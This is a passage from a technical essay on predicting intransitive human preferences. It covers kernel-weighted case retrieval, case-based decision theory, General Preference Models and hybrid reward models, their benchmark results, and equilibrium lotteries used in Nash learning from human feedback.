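The person's past choices then determine the two weights, and the formula gives a score to any flat with a known rent and travel time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that reward models for AI systems also depend on scoring items from their features. Developers often have only one comparison for every two responses, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward model instead learns to calculate a score from a numerical summary of the text, so it can score a response that nobody has compared with another.

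One person may make too few choices to show which features matter. Barreto and colleagues therefore learn features from many people's choices, then keep those features fixed and estimate only the new person's weights. This needs only a few choices from that person, even if nobody in the original group shared their preferences. In their analysis, part of the error shrinks only as the original group grows, however many choices each member makes. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore collect a few choices from each of many people.

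The personal reward is still one number per response, so collecting more of the new person's choices will not help it represent a cycle.

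## Predicting from retrieved cases: which inconsistencies survive

Case retrieval can reproduce a cycle only if it looks up past choices between similar pairs of options. If it looks up each option's record separately, it produces a ranking, as a scalar reward does.

### The algorithm

Suppose a person is choosing between flat A, which costs 1,000 a month and is 30 minutes from work, and flat B, which costs 1,200 and is 15 minutes away. A modeller who has the person's past choices can predict the new choice in five steps.

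1. Store each past choice as a case, including its date.
2. Measure the distance between the new choice and each case.
3. Keep only the closest cases, or keep them all and give the distant ones little weight.
4. Reduce the weight of old cases.
5. Add up the weights of the cases that favour each option. An option's share of the total is its predicted probability.

For a choice between two options, the prediction is

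P(A over B) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−dᵢ/h) · 2^(−tᵢ/H).

Here yᵢ is 1 if case i favours A and 0 if it favours B, dᵢ is the case's distance from the new choice, and tᵢ is its age. The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and H is the time a case takes to lose half its weight. Statisticians call the function that turns distance into weight a kernel, so this is a kernel-weighted vote.

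In the example, A is 200 cheaper than B and 15 minutes farther from work. Suppose the person has made three recent choices between a cheaper flat and a nearer one. Below, the distance between two choices is one unit for every 100 of difference in their rent gaps, plus one for every 10 minutes of difference in their travel gaps, and h is 1.

| Case | Rent gap | Travel gap | Flat chosen | Distance | Weight |
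|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 15 minutes | Cheaper | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 200 | 25 minutes | Nearer | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 400 | 15 minutes | Cheaper | 2.0 | 0.14 |

The two cases that favour the cheaper flat have a combined weight of 0.74 out of 1.11, so the prediction for A is 67%. If case 1 were a year old and weights halved every six months, its weight would fall to 0.15 and the prediction to 44%.

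Cases in *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) include the person's own explanation as well as the options and the outcome, and the person can answer "neutral".

*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) gives conditions under which a forecaster must use a weighted vote of this kind. Its example is a physician who predicts the result of a treatment from the records of past patients, some of them more like the new patient than others. The main condition is that the prediction from two sets of cases combined must lie between the predictions from each set alone. If a person's weekday choices give A 80% and their weekend choices give A 40%, all the choices together must give A between 40% and 80%. The order of the cases must also not matter, but recent cases can count for more if each case includes its date. The paper's proof covers choices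 with three or more possible outcomes, and a separate proof covers two.

Psychologists use much the same formula to explain how people classify things. In an exemplar model, a person decides whether an animal is a dog by comparing it with the dogs and other animals they remember, without using a rule or an image of the average dog. In the generalized context model, which Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, similarity falls exponentially with distance, and the model weights each feature by the attention the person pays to it. To predict preferences this way, the modeller treats the whole choice as the thing to classify and the chosen option as its category. The formula can predict well even if the person does not decide by remembering past choices.

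The half-life matters most when preferences change, as they did for S20, the participant in Birnbaum's experiment who followed one cycle throughout the last eight of 30 sessions. Those eight sessions make up 27% of the vote if every answer has equal weight, and 75% with a half-life of four sessions. But the weighted vote is only about as precise as one with 23 equally weighted answers, although S20 gave 60.

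### Comparing options or comparing pairs

Item-level retrieval scores each option using past choices that included it or a similar one. Pair-level retrieval uses past choices in which both options resembled the new ones or differed from each other in a similar way. The choice of method matters for Subject 1, whose choices among Tversky's five gambles formed five cycles of three. The predictions below are new calculations from the published choice shares, not results from Tversky's paper.

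The simplest item-level score is a gamble's win rate across its past choices, which ranges only from 46% for c to 54% for b. The modeller predicts the probability of choosing one gamble over another by dividing its win rate by the sum of both win rates. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which each gamble's reward is the logarithm of its win rate. It ranks the gambles b, a, e, d, c, as the scalar fit does, and all its predictions lie between 46% and 54%.

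For pair-level retrieval, the modeller can describe each pair of gambles by how many steps apart they are in the order from a, which has the highest payoff, to e, which has the highest probability of winning. To predict a choice between gambles two steps apart, the modeller retrieves all past choices between gambles that far apart and counts how often Subject 1 took the higher payoff. The predicted rates of choosing the higher payoff are 81%, 65%, 42.5% and 15% for one, two, three and four steps.

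These votes include past choices between the same two gambles. In a harder test, the modeller leaves out all 20 choices for one pair and predicts them from the pairs closest to it in number of steps. The table shows how often Subject 1 chose the higher payoff, along with the two predictions.

| Pair | Steps apart | Actual share | Item-level | Pair-level, with this pair left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
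| a and b | 1 | 75% | 49% | 83% |
| b and c | 1 | 85% | 54% | 80% |
| c and d | 1 | 80% | 49% | 82% |
| d and e | 1 | 85% | 49% | 80% |
| a and c | 2 | 70% | 53% | 63% |
| b and d | 2 | 65% | 52% | 65% |
| c and e | 2 | 60% | 48% | 68% |
| a and d | 3 | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| b and e | 3 | 40% | 52% | 45% |
| a and e | 4 | 15% | 51% | 43% |

Pair-level retrieval predicts the favourite in all ten pairs, so it reproduces all five cycles. Item-level retrieval gets only three favourites right, even though its scores include the choices it is predicting. Pair-level retrieval has a log loss of 0.587, compared with 0.691 for the scalar reward fitted to all 200 choices.

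The weakest pair-level prediction is for a and e. No other pair of gambles is four steps apart, so the vote has to use pairs three steps apart. It predicts 43%, but the actual share is 15%.

A small formula fits the choices almost as well as the stored cases do. It sets the probability of choosing the higher payoff to σ(2.5 − s), where s is the number of steps between the two gambles and σ is the logistic function. This gives 82%, 62%, 38% and 18% for one to four steps. Its log loss on all ten pairs is 0.568, compared with 0.566 for the pair-level vote with no pair left out. A formula of this kind can also extend a trend. When fitted to the other nine pairs, it predicts about 24% for a and e, which is much closer to the actual 15%.

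The improvement over a scalar reward therefore comes from describing the pair, not from storing cases. When Ranyard and colleagues compared the additive difference rule with a threshold rule, a model that predicts violations of weak stochastic transitivity fit best for two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions. An advantage of retrieval is that the modeller need not know the formula in advance, but someone still has to choose the number of steps as the measure of similarity between pairs.

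### Adding similarities or multiplying them

Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, compare two formulas for the similarity of two choices. Their models, called Gaussian processes, predict from similar past observations and also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Let k(x, y) be the similarity of two options. If the new choice is between A and B, and the person once chose X over Y, the two formulas are:

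- item-level: k(A, X) + k(B, Y) − k(A, Y) − k(B, X)
- pair-level: k(A, X) · k(B, Y) − k(A, Y) · k(B, X)

Suppose A is identical to X, so their similarity is 1, and every other similarity is 0. The item-level formula gives 1, so the old choice of X over Y counts in A's favour even though B is nothing like Y. The pair-level formula gives 0, because choosing X over Y is no evidence about a choice between A and B.

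The item-level formula follows from assuming that each option has a utility, so its predictions always form a ranking. Chau and colleagues prove that the pair-level formula, with a suitable k, can come as close as one likes to any continuous pattern of preferences between pairs, including cycles. *A kernel-based framework for learning graded relations from data* (2011) had already proved a more limited version.

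That flexibility can make predictions less accurate when there is little data. Chau and colleagues simulated contests among 30 items and trained both kinds of model on 70% of the results. When the criterion for winning depended on which types of item met, only the item-level model became much less accurate. When a single criterion decided every contest and the data were sparse, the item-level model predicted better.

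In real fights between male Cape dwarf chameleons, the pair-level model predicted 78% of the unseen results and the item-level model 51%. For flat lizards, the figures were 83% and 80%, which is not a significant difference.

Chau and colleagues see these results as evidence that real preferences often fail to form a ranking, but their American football results are a reason for caution. The pair-level model was right 59% of the time and the item-level model 51%, but a plain logistic regression on the teams' statistics was right 65% of the time. Because that regression learns from every match in both orders, it in effect gives each team a single score. A scalar score therefore beat the model that can represent cycles, so the item-level model's poor result must have had some cause other than its inability to represent them. None of the datasets contains one person's choices.

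### Case-based decision theory

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that people themselves decide by recalling similar cases. In the theory that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) set out, a case consists of a problem, the act the person chose and the result. Faced with a new problem p, the person gives each available act a the value

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r).

The sum covers the past cases in which the person chose a. In each case, q is the problem, s(p, q) is its similarity to the new problem p, and u(r) is the utility of the result. Suppose someone has eaten at a café ten times, with a utility of 1 each time, and at a restaurant twice, with a utility of 4 each time. If every occasion has a similarity of 1 to the present one, the café's value is 10 and the restaurant's is 8. The person goes back to the café, although the average meal there was worse.

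In item-level retrieval, the person evaluates any two acts from completely different sets of cases, as Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992) point out in *Case-Based Decision Theory*. An act the person has never tried has a value of zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) avoid this in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* by also counting results from similar acts. Someone thinking of buying a house in a neighbourhood where she used to own another can then draw on that experience.

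Within any one problem, each act still has a single value, and an axiom in the 1997 paper requires the person to rank the available acts transitively. Cycles are possible if each pair on offer counts as a separate problem. The café can then have one value against the restaurant and another against the canteen, because the person recalls different cases in the two problems.

The theory also requires the outcome of each choice, which a record of choices seldom includes. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses only the choices and their intensity, measured for example by the amount spent. In its model, the more often and the more intensely someone has chosen an option, the more likely they are to choose it again. The model covers only two options, so no cycle can arise. With three or more, a rule that always favours the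 option with the larger past share would rank them.

### When a language model uses the history

Many personalised reward models give a language model some of the user's past comparisons as cases, but the model usually still scores each new response separately. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, in which the developer adds the user's history to the prompt. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) likewise uses a small set of past comparisons to adapt a reward function that gives each response one number.

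As long as the history stays the same, these scores rank the responses to any one prompt, even if the history contains the same cycle a hundred times. Wang and colleagues found that such models often fail to use the information about which response the user preferred, and they propose storing the history in a small set of adjustable weights instead. That may improve the scores, but they would still form a ranking because each response has only one score.

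Retrieval can remove the guarantee of a ranking, depending on what the developer uses to search the history.

| What the search uses | Score of response A | Do the scores always form a ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the history is fixed) | The same in every comparison | Yes |
| The prompt | The same in every comparison for that prompt | Yes |
| The prompt and response A | The same in every comparison for that prompt | Yes |
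| The prompt and both responses | Can change with the other response | No |

In the last row, each comparison can retrieve a different history. Response A might score 2 against B's 1, B might score 2 against C's 1, and C might score 2 against A's 1. A's score is then 2 in one comparison and 1 in another, and the predictions form a cycle.

Such a cycle may reflect the person's choices, or the search may have returned different histories because of some irrelevant wording. Scoring all three responses again with one combined history always removes the cycle, so it can't show whether the search is responsible. The developer can check the retrieved cases instead. If the comparisons of A with C retrieved past choices in which the person preferred responses like C to responses like A, the cycle has some basis. If the retrieved cases have little to do with the difference between A and C, it probably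 has none.

### Storing the whole menu

Case retrieval preserves context effects only if each case includes every option on offer. The shopper discussed earlier chose the target beer 40 times out of 100 without the decoy. With the decoy on offer, the shopper chose the target 55 times out of 100 and the decoy twice.

Developers often break choices from larger menus into pairs. Here that gives 95 choices of the target over the competitor and 103 of the competitor over the target. The vote then gives the target 48% on either menu, so the attraction effect disappears from the predictions. If each case includes the whole menu, the model retrieves the 100 choices made with the decoy when predicting a new choice with the decoy, and the target gets 55%.

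This works for the same three beers, but not for the shopper's first choice between three wines. To predict the same effect for wine, the modeller has to describe each option by its role on the menu, such as whether it beats another option outright or has the middle price. A menu of wines with a decoy then resembles a menu of beers with a decoy. If the distance depends on the type of product instead, the vote will use past choices of wine, even if none of those menus had a decoy.

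Predicting from whole menus also takes more data than predicting from pairs. Twenty options form 190 pairs but 1,140 menus of three, so few menus will come up twice. Describing menus by the roles of their options reduces the problem if the person responds to decoys in the same way across products. The modeller also needs to record how the options were displayed, because the attraction effect depends on the display.

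### How many cases to retrieve

A prediction from a single retrieved case copies whatever the person did in that case, including slips. Suppose someone has a stable preference between two options but slips on 10% of choices. A model that uses one past choice between the same two options is right if the person follows their preference both times or slips both times, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A majority vote among several past choices does better.

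| Past choices in the vote | Share of new choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 89% |
| Very many | 90% |

No model can do better than 90% here, because nobody can predict the new slips. Five repeats are nearly enough to reach that limit, but everyday records seldom contain five choices between the same two options.

Courts deliberately take a similar risk. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares judging with AI alignment, explains that precedent can bind judges to earlier decisions they disagree with. When precedents support more than one answer, judges turn to considerations such as justice or policy. A retrieval vote has no such second step, so conflicting cases move the prediction towards 50%.

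Retrieving more cases reduces the effect of slips but brings in choices less like the new one. For Subject 1, suppose a past choice loses a fixed fraction of its weight for every step between its gap and the new choice's gap. The table shows the predicted share for the higher payoff, with no pairs left out.

| Weight kept per step of difference | 1 step apart | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
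| 0% | 81% | 65% | 43% | 15% |
| 20% | 78% | 65% | 47% | 27% |
| 50% | 73% | 65% | 54% | 45% |
| 80% | 66% | 63% | 59% | 57% |
| 100% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

At 20%, every favourite is still correct. At 50%, the model predicts the wrong favourite for pairs of gambles three steps apart. It still predicts three cycles of three gambles, but only one of them, a-c-e, is among Subject 1's five. At 80%, the model predicts no cycles and ranks the gambles by payoff. Too much smoothing can therefore replace a person's real cycles with false ones before it removes all cycles.

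Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested different numbers of retrieved cases on a related task. Their method finds past decisions with similar wording, has a person or a language model select those that apply as precedents, and bases the new decision on them. They used it to decide whether to remove comments from three Reddit communities and to predict how toxic two groups of people would find social media posts. With 15 retrieved cases, a language model using precedents matched the actual decisions of four of the five groups 21 to 33 percentage points more often than one using written guidelines. The fifth group showed no significant difference.

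Results were erratic with only one or three retrieved cases. Accuracy levelled off at three to five cases for some groups but was still rising at ten for another, and the differences in accuracy between neighbouring numbers of cases were not significant. A modeller therefore can't take the right number from someone else's study. The results concern group judgments about single items, so they do not show how the number of cases affects one person's cycles.

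Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants to make their own final decisions after choosing the precedents. In the four groups where the precedents had helped, these decisions, which the precedents did not bind, were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines. The gain came from making the similar cases binding rather than only showing them to people.

### What counts as similar

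A poor measure of similarity can produce a cycle even if the person has a perfect ranking and never slips. Suppose someone always rents the cheaper flat, and the record contains three choices:

- Northside at 950 over Riverside at 1,050
- Riverside at 900 over Old Town at 1,000
- Old Town at 800 over Northside at 1,200

The person now sees a Northside flat at 900, a Riverside flat at 1,000 and an Old Town flat at 1,100. If the model matches flats by neighbourhood alone, it predicts Northside over Riverside, Riverside over Old Town and Old Town over Northside. The last prediction is wrong because the Old Town flat is now 200 more expensive than the Northside flat. Each retrieved choice is correct, but the similarity measure leaves out the rent gap, the only feature that matters to this person. If the measure included it, the model would not treat the third case as similar.

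More data does not solve this problem. If Old Town flats have usually been cheaper than Northside ones, extra cases will make the wrong prediction more confident. A cycle in a retrieval model's predictions is therefore much weaker evidence than a cycle in the person's repeated answers to the same three questions.

A measure that suits one person may also fail for another. Counting the steps between gambles works for Subject 1, but suppose someone likes gamble c best and likes the others less the farther they are from c. This person takes the higher payoff when choosing c over d or d over e, and the lower payoff when choosing b over a or c over b. The vote on neighbouring gambles is therefore split evenly between the higher and lower payoff, although a scalar reward would correctly predict the preferred gamble in all four pairs. The measure needs to include the two gambles' positions in the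 order as well as the distance between them.

*On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) proposes estimating the similarity function from the data. One way is to give each feature its own weight in the distance, predict each past choice from the others, and keep the weights that predict best. For the person who always rents the cheaper flat, this should give a large weight to rent and almost none to neighbourhood. But one person's record may be too short to estimate many weights. Learning the weights also violates the main condition that Billot and colleagues use to justify the vote, because new cases can change how much the old ones count. The prediction from two sets of cases combined may then fall outside the range between the predictions from each set alone.

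When cases are text, Chen and Zhang measure distance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Two descriptions of flats can have similar embeddings because both mention a balcony, even if the person cares only about the rent. The later step of marking which cases apply can remove such matches, but it cannot add a relevant case that the search missed.

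### When no past choice is close

With 100 flats, a record of 200 choices covers at most 4% of the possible pairs, so most predictions depend on cases that are only roughly similar. The formula's output doesn't show how similar they are, because the formula divides by the total weight. Billot and colleagues point out that if there is only one case, the vote gives 100% to whatever happened in it, however different the new situation is. They intend the formula for large sets of cases.

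A simple remedy is to add some weight for a default prediction:

P(A over B) = (Σ wᵢyᵢ + m · p₀) / (Σ wᵢ + m).

Here p₀ is the default and m is its weight. With p₀ = 50% and m = 1, a single identical case in favour of A gives a prediction of 75%, and a distant case with a weight of 0.1 gives only 55%.

The default can also be the prediction of a Bradley-Terry model. The combined model then follows the person's fitted ranking where there are few similar cases, and departs from it where enough similar cases disagree. For the person who follows a cycle 80% of the time, the scalar fit gave A a 78% chance against C when the record held only ten choices between them and A had won two. With m = 5 and those ten choices as cases, the combined model gives A a 39% chance, which puts C ahead again. A larger m would reduce the effect of slips more, but it would take more choices to restore a real cycle.

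The modeller can also fill gaps by asking the person more questions. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build a collection of cases for AI systems that answer sensitive questions. The researchers started with 33 legal questions and asked 20 legal experts which details would affect how an AI system should respond. A language model then wrote new versions of the questions, varying one detail at a time. The researchers planned to have members of the public judge possible responses to these versions.

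The same approach could work for one person's choices. If someone has chosen a closer flat over one that costs 100 a month less, the modeller can ask about the same two flats with rent gaps of 150, 200 and 300. The answers show where the preference changes and supply cases close to the choices that are hardest to predict. They also help to test the similarity measure. If the preference changes with the rent gap but not with the neighbourhood, the measure should give rent more weight. Feng and colleagues warn that questions make poor precedents if they leave out important details or if people do not care about the outcome. A person who is nearly indifferent between two flats may answer differently next time, so the modeller should repeat such questions before storing the answers as cases.

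## Learned models that drop transitivity, and how to choose from them

A scalar reward can score options the person has never faced, but it always implies a ranking, so it can't reproduce a cycle. Pair-level retrieval can, but it needs past choices close to the new one. A third approach, which researchers call a general preference model, learns from recorded choices as a scalar reward does. It scores pairs of options instead of single options, so its predictions can form cycles.

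*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that most theoretical work on learning from human feedback assumes a formula like Bradley and Terry's, which rules out cycles. A model without that assumption can predict a cycle among the leading options. It then does not identify a best one, so the modeller needs another rule for choosing.

### Classifiers that read both options

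The simplest pairwise model is a classifier that reads both options at once. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model a text and two summaries of it, and trains the model to predict which summary people judged better. The design doesn't tie the prediction for one pair to the predictions for other pairs, so the classifier can learn a cycle.

A flexible classifier also depends less than a Bradley-Terry model on which pairs the record contains. Munos and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, the classifier would learn the true probability for every pair in the record, however rare, whereas a Bradley-Terry model's scores can shift with the mix of pairs. With limited data, the classifier may still predict rare pairs badly.

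*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of pairwise classifiers. The first is that they need more computation. A scalar reward model runs once per option, but a classifier runs once per pair, so comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 runs instead of 100.

The other drawback is that the order of the options affects the prediction. A classifier might give A a 70% chance against B when A comes first, but only 55% when B does. Developers reduce the problem by shuffling the order during training, and they can average the two predictions, here to 62.5%, with twice the computation. Without averaging, a bias towards the first option can create a false cycle. If three options are equally good and the modeller presents A before B, B before C and C before A, the classifier will rate A above B, B above C and C above A.

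### One position per option

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues avoids both drawbacks. It reads each option separately, as a scalar reward model does, but gives it a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score. In the smallest version, the list has two numbers, so each option is a point on a plane. If A is at (a₁, a₂) and B is at (b₁, b₂), the score of A over B is

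s(A over B) = λ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁), and P(A over B) = σ(s).

Here λ is a scale that the model calculates from the prompt. The score is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping A and B reverses its sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

Suppose the three options lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1.

| Option | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
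| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

For points on this circle, the score is λ times the sine of the angle from the first option to the second. The angles from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are all 120 degrees, which has a sine of 0.87. With λ = 1.6, every score is 1.39, which gives a probability of 80%. The model therefore reproduces the 80% cycle, for which a Bradley-Terry model could only predict 50% on each pair.

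An option on the circle beats every option less than 180 degrees ahead of it. Preferences can form a cycle only if the options span more than half of the circle; otherwise, they form a ranking.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. If each option's first number is its scalar reward and its second is 1, the options lie on a straight line and the score with λ = 1 is r(A) − r(B). The version that Zhang and colleagues train keeps every embedding at length 1, so it can't match this case exactly, but it can approximate it by placing the options on a short arc and using a large scale.

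One circle can also describe most of the choices of Tversky's Subject 1. Suppose the five gambles lie 72 degrees apart on the circle, in order from the highest payoff to the highest probability of winning, with a scale of 1.5 (these are round numbers, not fitted to the data).

| Steps apart | Predicted share choosing the higher payoff | Subject 1's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 71% | 65% |
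| 3 | 29% | 43% |
| 4 | 19% | 15% |

This layout predicts the favourite in all ten pairs and has a log loss of 0.577, compared with 0.691 for the fitted scalar reward. A full fit would estimate four angle differences and one scale, only one more parameter than the Bradley-Terry model.

Larger versions add more planes. Each plane contributes a score with its own scale, and the model adds up the scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough planes the model can match any table of log-odds; two planes are always enough for five options.

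Economists used functions of this kind earlier. In 1974 Wayne Shafer described a consumer by a function of two bundles of goods that is positive when the consumer prefers the first and changes sign when the bundles are swapped. Peter Fishburn extended the idea to lotteries in the early 1980s. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites Fishburn's theory as the origin of the General Preference Model's formula. The regret formula and Tversky's additive difference model are also skew-symmetric, but they specify how the person compares options, whereas the General Preference Model learns the positions from the choices.

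### An option that beats a whole cycle

A person may have a clear favourite but choose in a cycle among the other options. A model that places the options in a single plane cannot represent this. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, the scores of a fourth option D against them add up to zero wherever D is, so D cannot beat all three.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that on one plane, no option can beat every member of a cycle. With two planes, D can beat A, B and C because the first plane can hold their cycle while the second places all three at the same point and D where it beats them. But they also prove that, for any fixed number of planes, there are cycles for which no option can beat every member.

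Their proof of this second part establishes less than they state. It assumes the cycle is placed identically in every plane, then shows that no position for D works. But a model could represent the same cycle on one plane and keep another free, as in the two-plane construction. So the proof describes a bad layout that training might produce, but doesn't show that these preferences are impossible to represent.

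If the model must also match the strength of each preference, two planes can fit all ten of Subject 1's log-odds exactly. That fit needs both planes, though, and leaves no position for a sixth gamble that beats the other five.

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which Huang and colleagues propose, adds a scalar reward to the cyclic score:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score(A, B).

Suppose D has a reward of 3 and A, B and C each have 0. With one plane and a scale of 1.6, the cyclic score is at least −1.6, so D's total against any of them is at least 1.4. D therefore wins at least 80% of the time, and A, B and C still form a cycle.

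The hybrid is equivalent to a General Preference Model with one extra plane, in which every option has the same second number. A General Preference Model with that extra plane can therefore represent the same preferences, but training can find the favourite more easily with the hybrid.

A trained model may not separate the log-odds cleanly into a ranking part and a cyclic part, even though its formula resembles that division. The cyclic score is free of any ranking only if the embeddings average to zero. In one model that Huang and colleagues trained, the embeddings averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The scalar reward alone may therefore not represent the person's underlying ranking.

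### What the benchmarks measured

Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model on four sets of cyclic preferences, and its accuracy was 100% on all of them. A Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking must get at least one choice wrong in each cycle of three, so a scalar reward could score at most 67%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results were close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues compare them with random guessing. They also tested the models on the dataset used for training, though with different comparison pairs. The results show that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but they are weak evidence that it can predict new ones.

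Zhang and colleagues built the cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI responses with AI-generated ratings for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and following instructions, rather than from anyone's choices. They looked for three responses where A scored higher than B on one criterion, B higher than C on another, and C higher than A on a third or on the first again. They recorded all three comparisons as preferences, leaving out the criterion. The adviser's cycle has the same structure, with the day of the week as the missing circumstance. A scalar reward that took the criterion as an input could fit every preference.

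Huang and colleagues used the same dataset and added a fourth response that beat the other three on every criterion. Three of the six pairs in each group included this favourite, and the other three formed a cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to pick the favourite, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid learned to pick the favourite sooner than a General Preference Model with two planes and ended with higher accuracy. A model with one plane failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem predicts.

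The differences are smaller on ordinary preference data. Both papers report how often models trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs picked the better response. The table gives the best result for each type of model. RewardBench 2 is a harder version of RewardBench.

| Benchmark | Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
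| RewardBench | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The large gain with the small model on RewardBench almost disappears on RewardBench 2. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.5% with the Llama model and both alternatives scored 73.5%, a difference of one question out of 102. Neither benchmark was designed to contain cycles, so a better score may simply come from a more flexible model.

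None of these results come from one person's repeated choices. The papers show that a network can store a cycle with little overhead, but not that a real person's cycles help predict that person's next choice.

Adapting the model to one person would be simple in principle. A developer could learn the positions from many people's choices, as Barreto and colleagues do with features for scalar rewards, and then estimate only a scale for each plane from the new person's choices. The scales would need to allow negative values, because a person might follow the same cycle in the opposite direction. Neither paper tests this method.

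### Scores that depend on the whole menu

A pairwise model cannot represent an attraction effect, because its score for the target beer against the competitor does not involve the decoy. A set-dependent choice model can, because it scores each option in light of everything else on offer. DeepHalo, the neural network mentioned at the start, belongs to this family. In a simple version, the score of option x on a menu is

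r(x) + Σ h(z, x),

where the sum covers every other option z on the menu. The term h(z, x) is the amount by which the presence of z raises or lowers the score of x. The softmax form then turns the scores into choice probabilities.

To match the beer example, the decoy must raise the target's score by 0.65, the same as the bonus calculated earlier, and leave the competitor's score unchanged. In this model, that number applies only to these beers. Twenty products would need 380 such numbers, so in practice a network has to calculate them from the products' features, such as price and quality.

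The same model can represent cycles because it can set the gap between any two options freely. But pairwise choices alone do not determine its predictions for larger menus. Suppose a person chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60%. If the modeller attributes each preference equally to a higher score for the winner and a lower one for the loser, the model predicts that the person will choose A 51% of the time, B 24% and C 25% from a menu of all three. If the modeller attributes each preference entirely to a higher score for the winner, the shares are 51%, 30% and 19%. Both versions fit the pairwise choices exactly, so only choices from the full menu can show which is right.

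### A lottery when no option beats all others

The first step in choosing an output is to check whether one option beats every other. If one does, a cycle among the rest does not matter. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports how often an AI judge's preferences contain any cycle separately from how often no response beats all the others.

In the example with A, B and C, each option loses to another. A standard solution from game theory is to choose at random, with probabilities that no rival can exploit. Write each preference as a margin over one half: 0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C, and 0.1 for C over A. If the lottery picks the options with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C), its average margin must be zero against each of them:

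- against A: 0.1·p(C) − 0.3·p(B) = 0
- against B: 0.3·p(A) − 0.2·p(C) = 0
- against C: 0.2·p(B) − 0.1·p(A) = 0

So p(A) is twice p(B) and p(C) is three times p(B), which gives probabilities of 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C. When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace this solution to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. It has several names, including maximal lottery and von Neumann winner. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. Otherwise, a modeller can find the probabilities with linear programming. For Subject 1, they are about 32% each for a and d, 12% each for b and c, and 11% for e.

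In the example, C gets the largest share even though A has the best record. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B and C win 45% each. This is because C is the only option that beats A, and the lottery is designed to withstand the worst possible rival, not to predict what the person will choose.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) applies a different rule to the same preferences. It represents them as a weighted graph and derives the output from a Markov chain, which moves between options at random. For example, a simple chain could start with any option, compare it with a randomly chosen rival, keep the winner and repeat. The table shows how often each rule would pick each option in the long run.

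| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fitted scalar reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equilibrium lottery | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Random walk that keeps the winner | 42% | 27% | 31% |

A modeller who accepts a cycle therefore still has to decide what the output is for. The lottery also depends on how preference is measured. Zhang and colleagues train on log-odds instead of probabilities, which would change the lottery to 32%, 15% and 53%.

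### Training a system to play the game

A language model can produce too many responses for anyone to list them all and solve for a lottery. But it already chooses its responses at random, so developers can train it towards the right probabilities. Munos and colleagues call their method Nash learning from human feedback. It works like this:

1. The language model writes a response, and a rival model writes another.
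2. A preference model estimates the probability that the first response is better.
3. Training makes the first response more likely if that probability is above one half, and less likely if it is below.
4. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started.

The process aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The penalty ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also explains, but it shifts the result towards the original model's behaviour.

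In self-play, the rival is the current version of the language model. Suppose the model starts by giving A, B and C equal probability. A wins 57% of the time against this mixture, so training makes A more common. That helps C, which beats A. As C becomes more common, B starts to win, and then A again. The probabilities can keep circling the equilibrium, although their average over time approaches it. Munos and colleagues avoid this by making the rival a blend of the current and original models, and they prove that the probabilities themselves then converge to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty.

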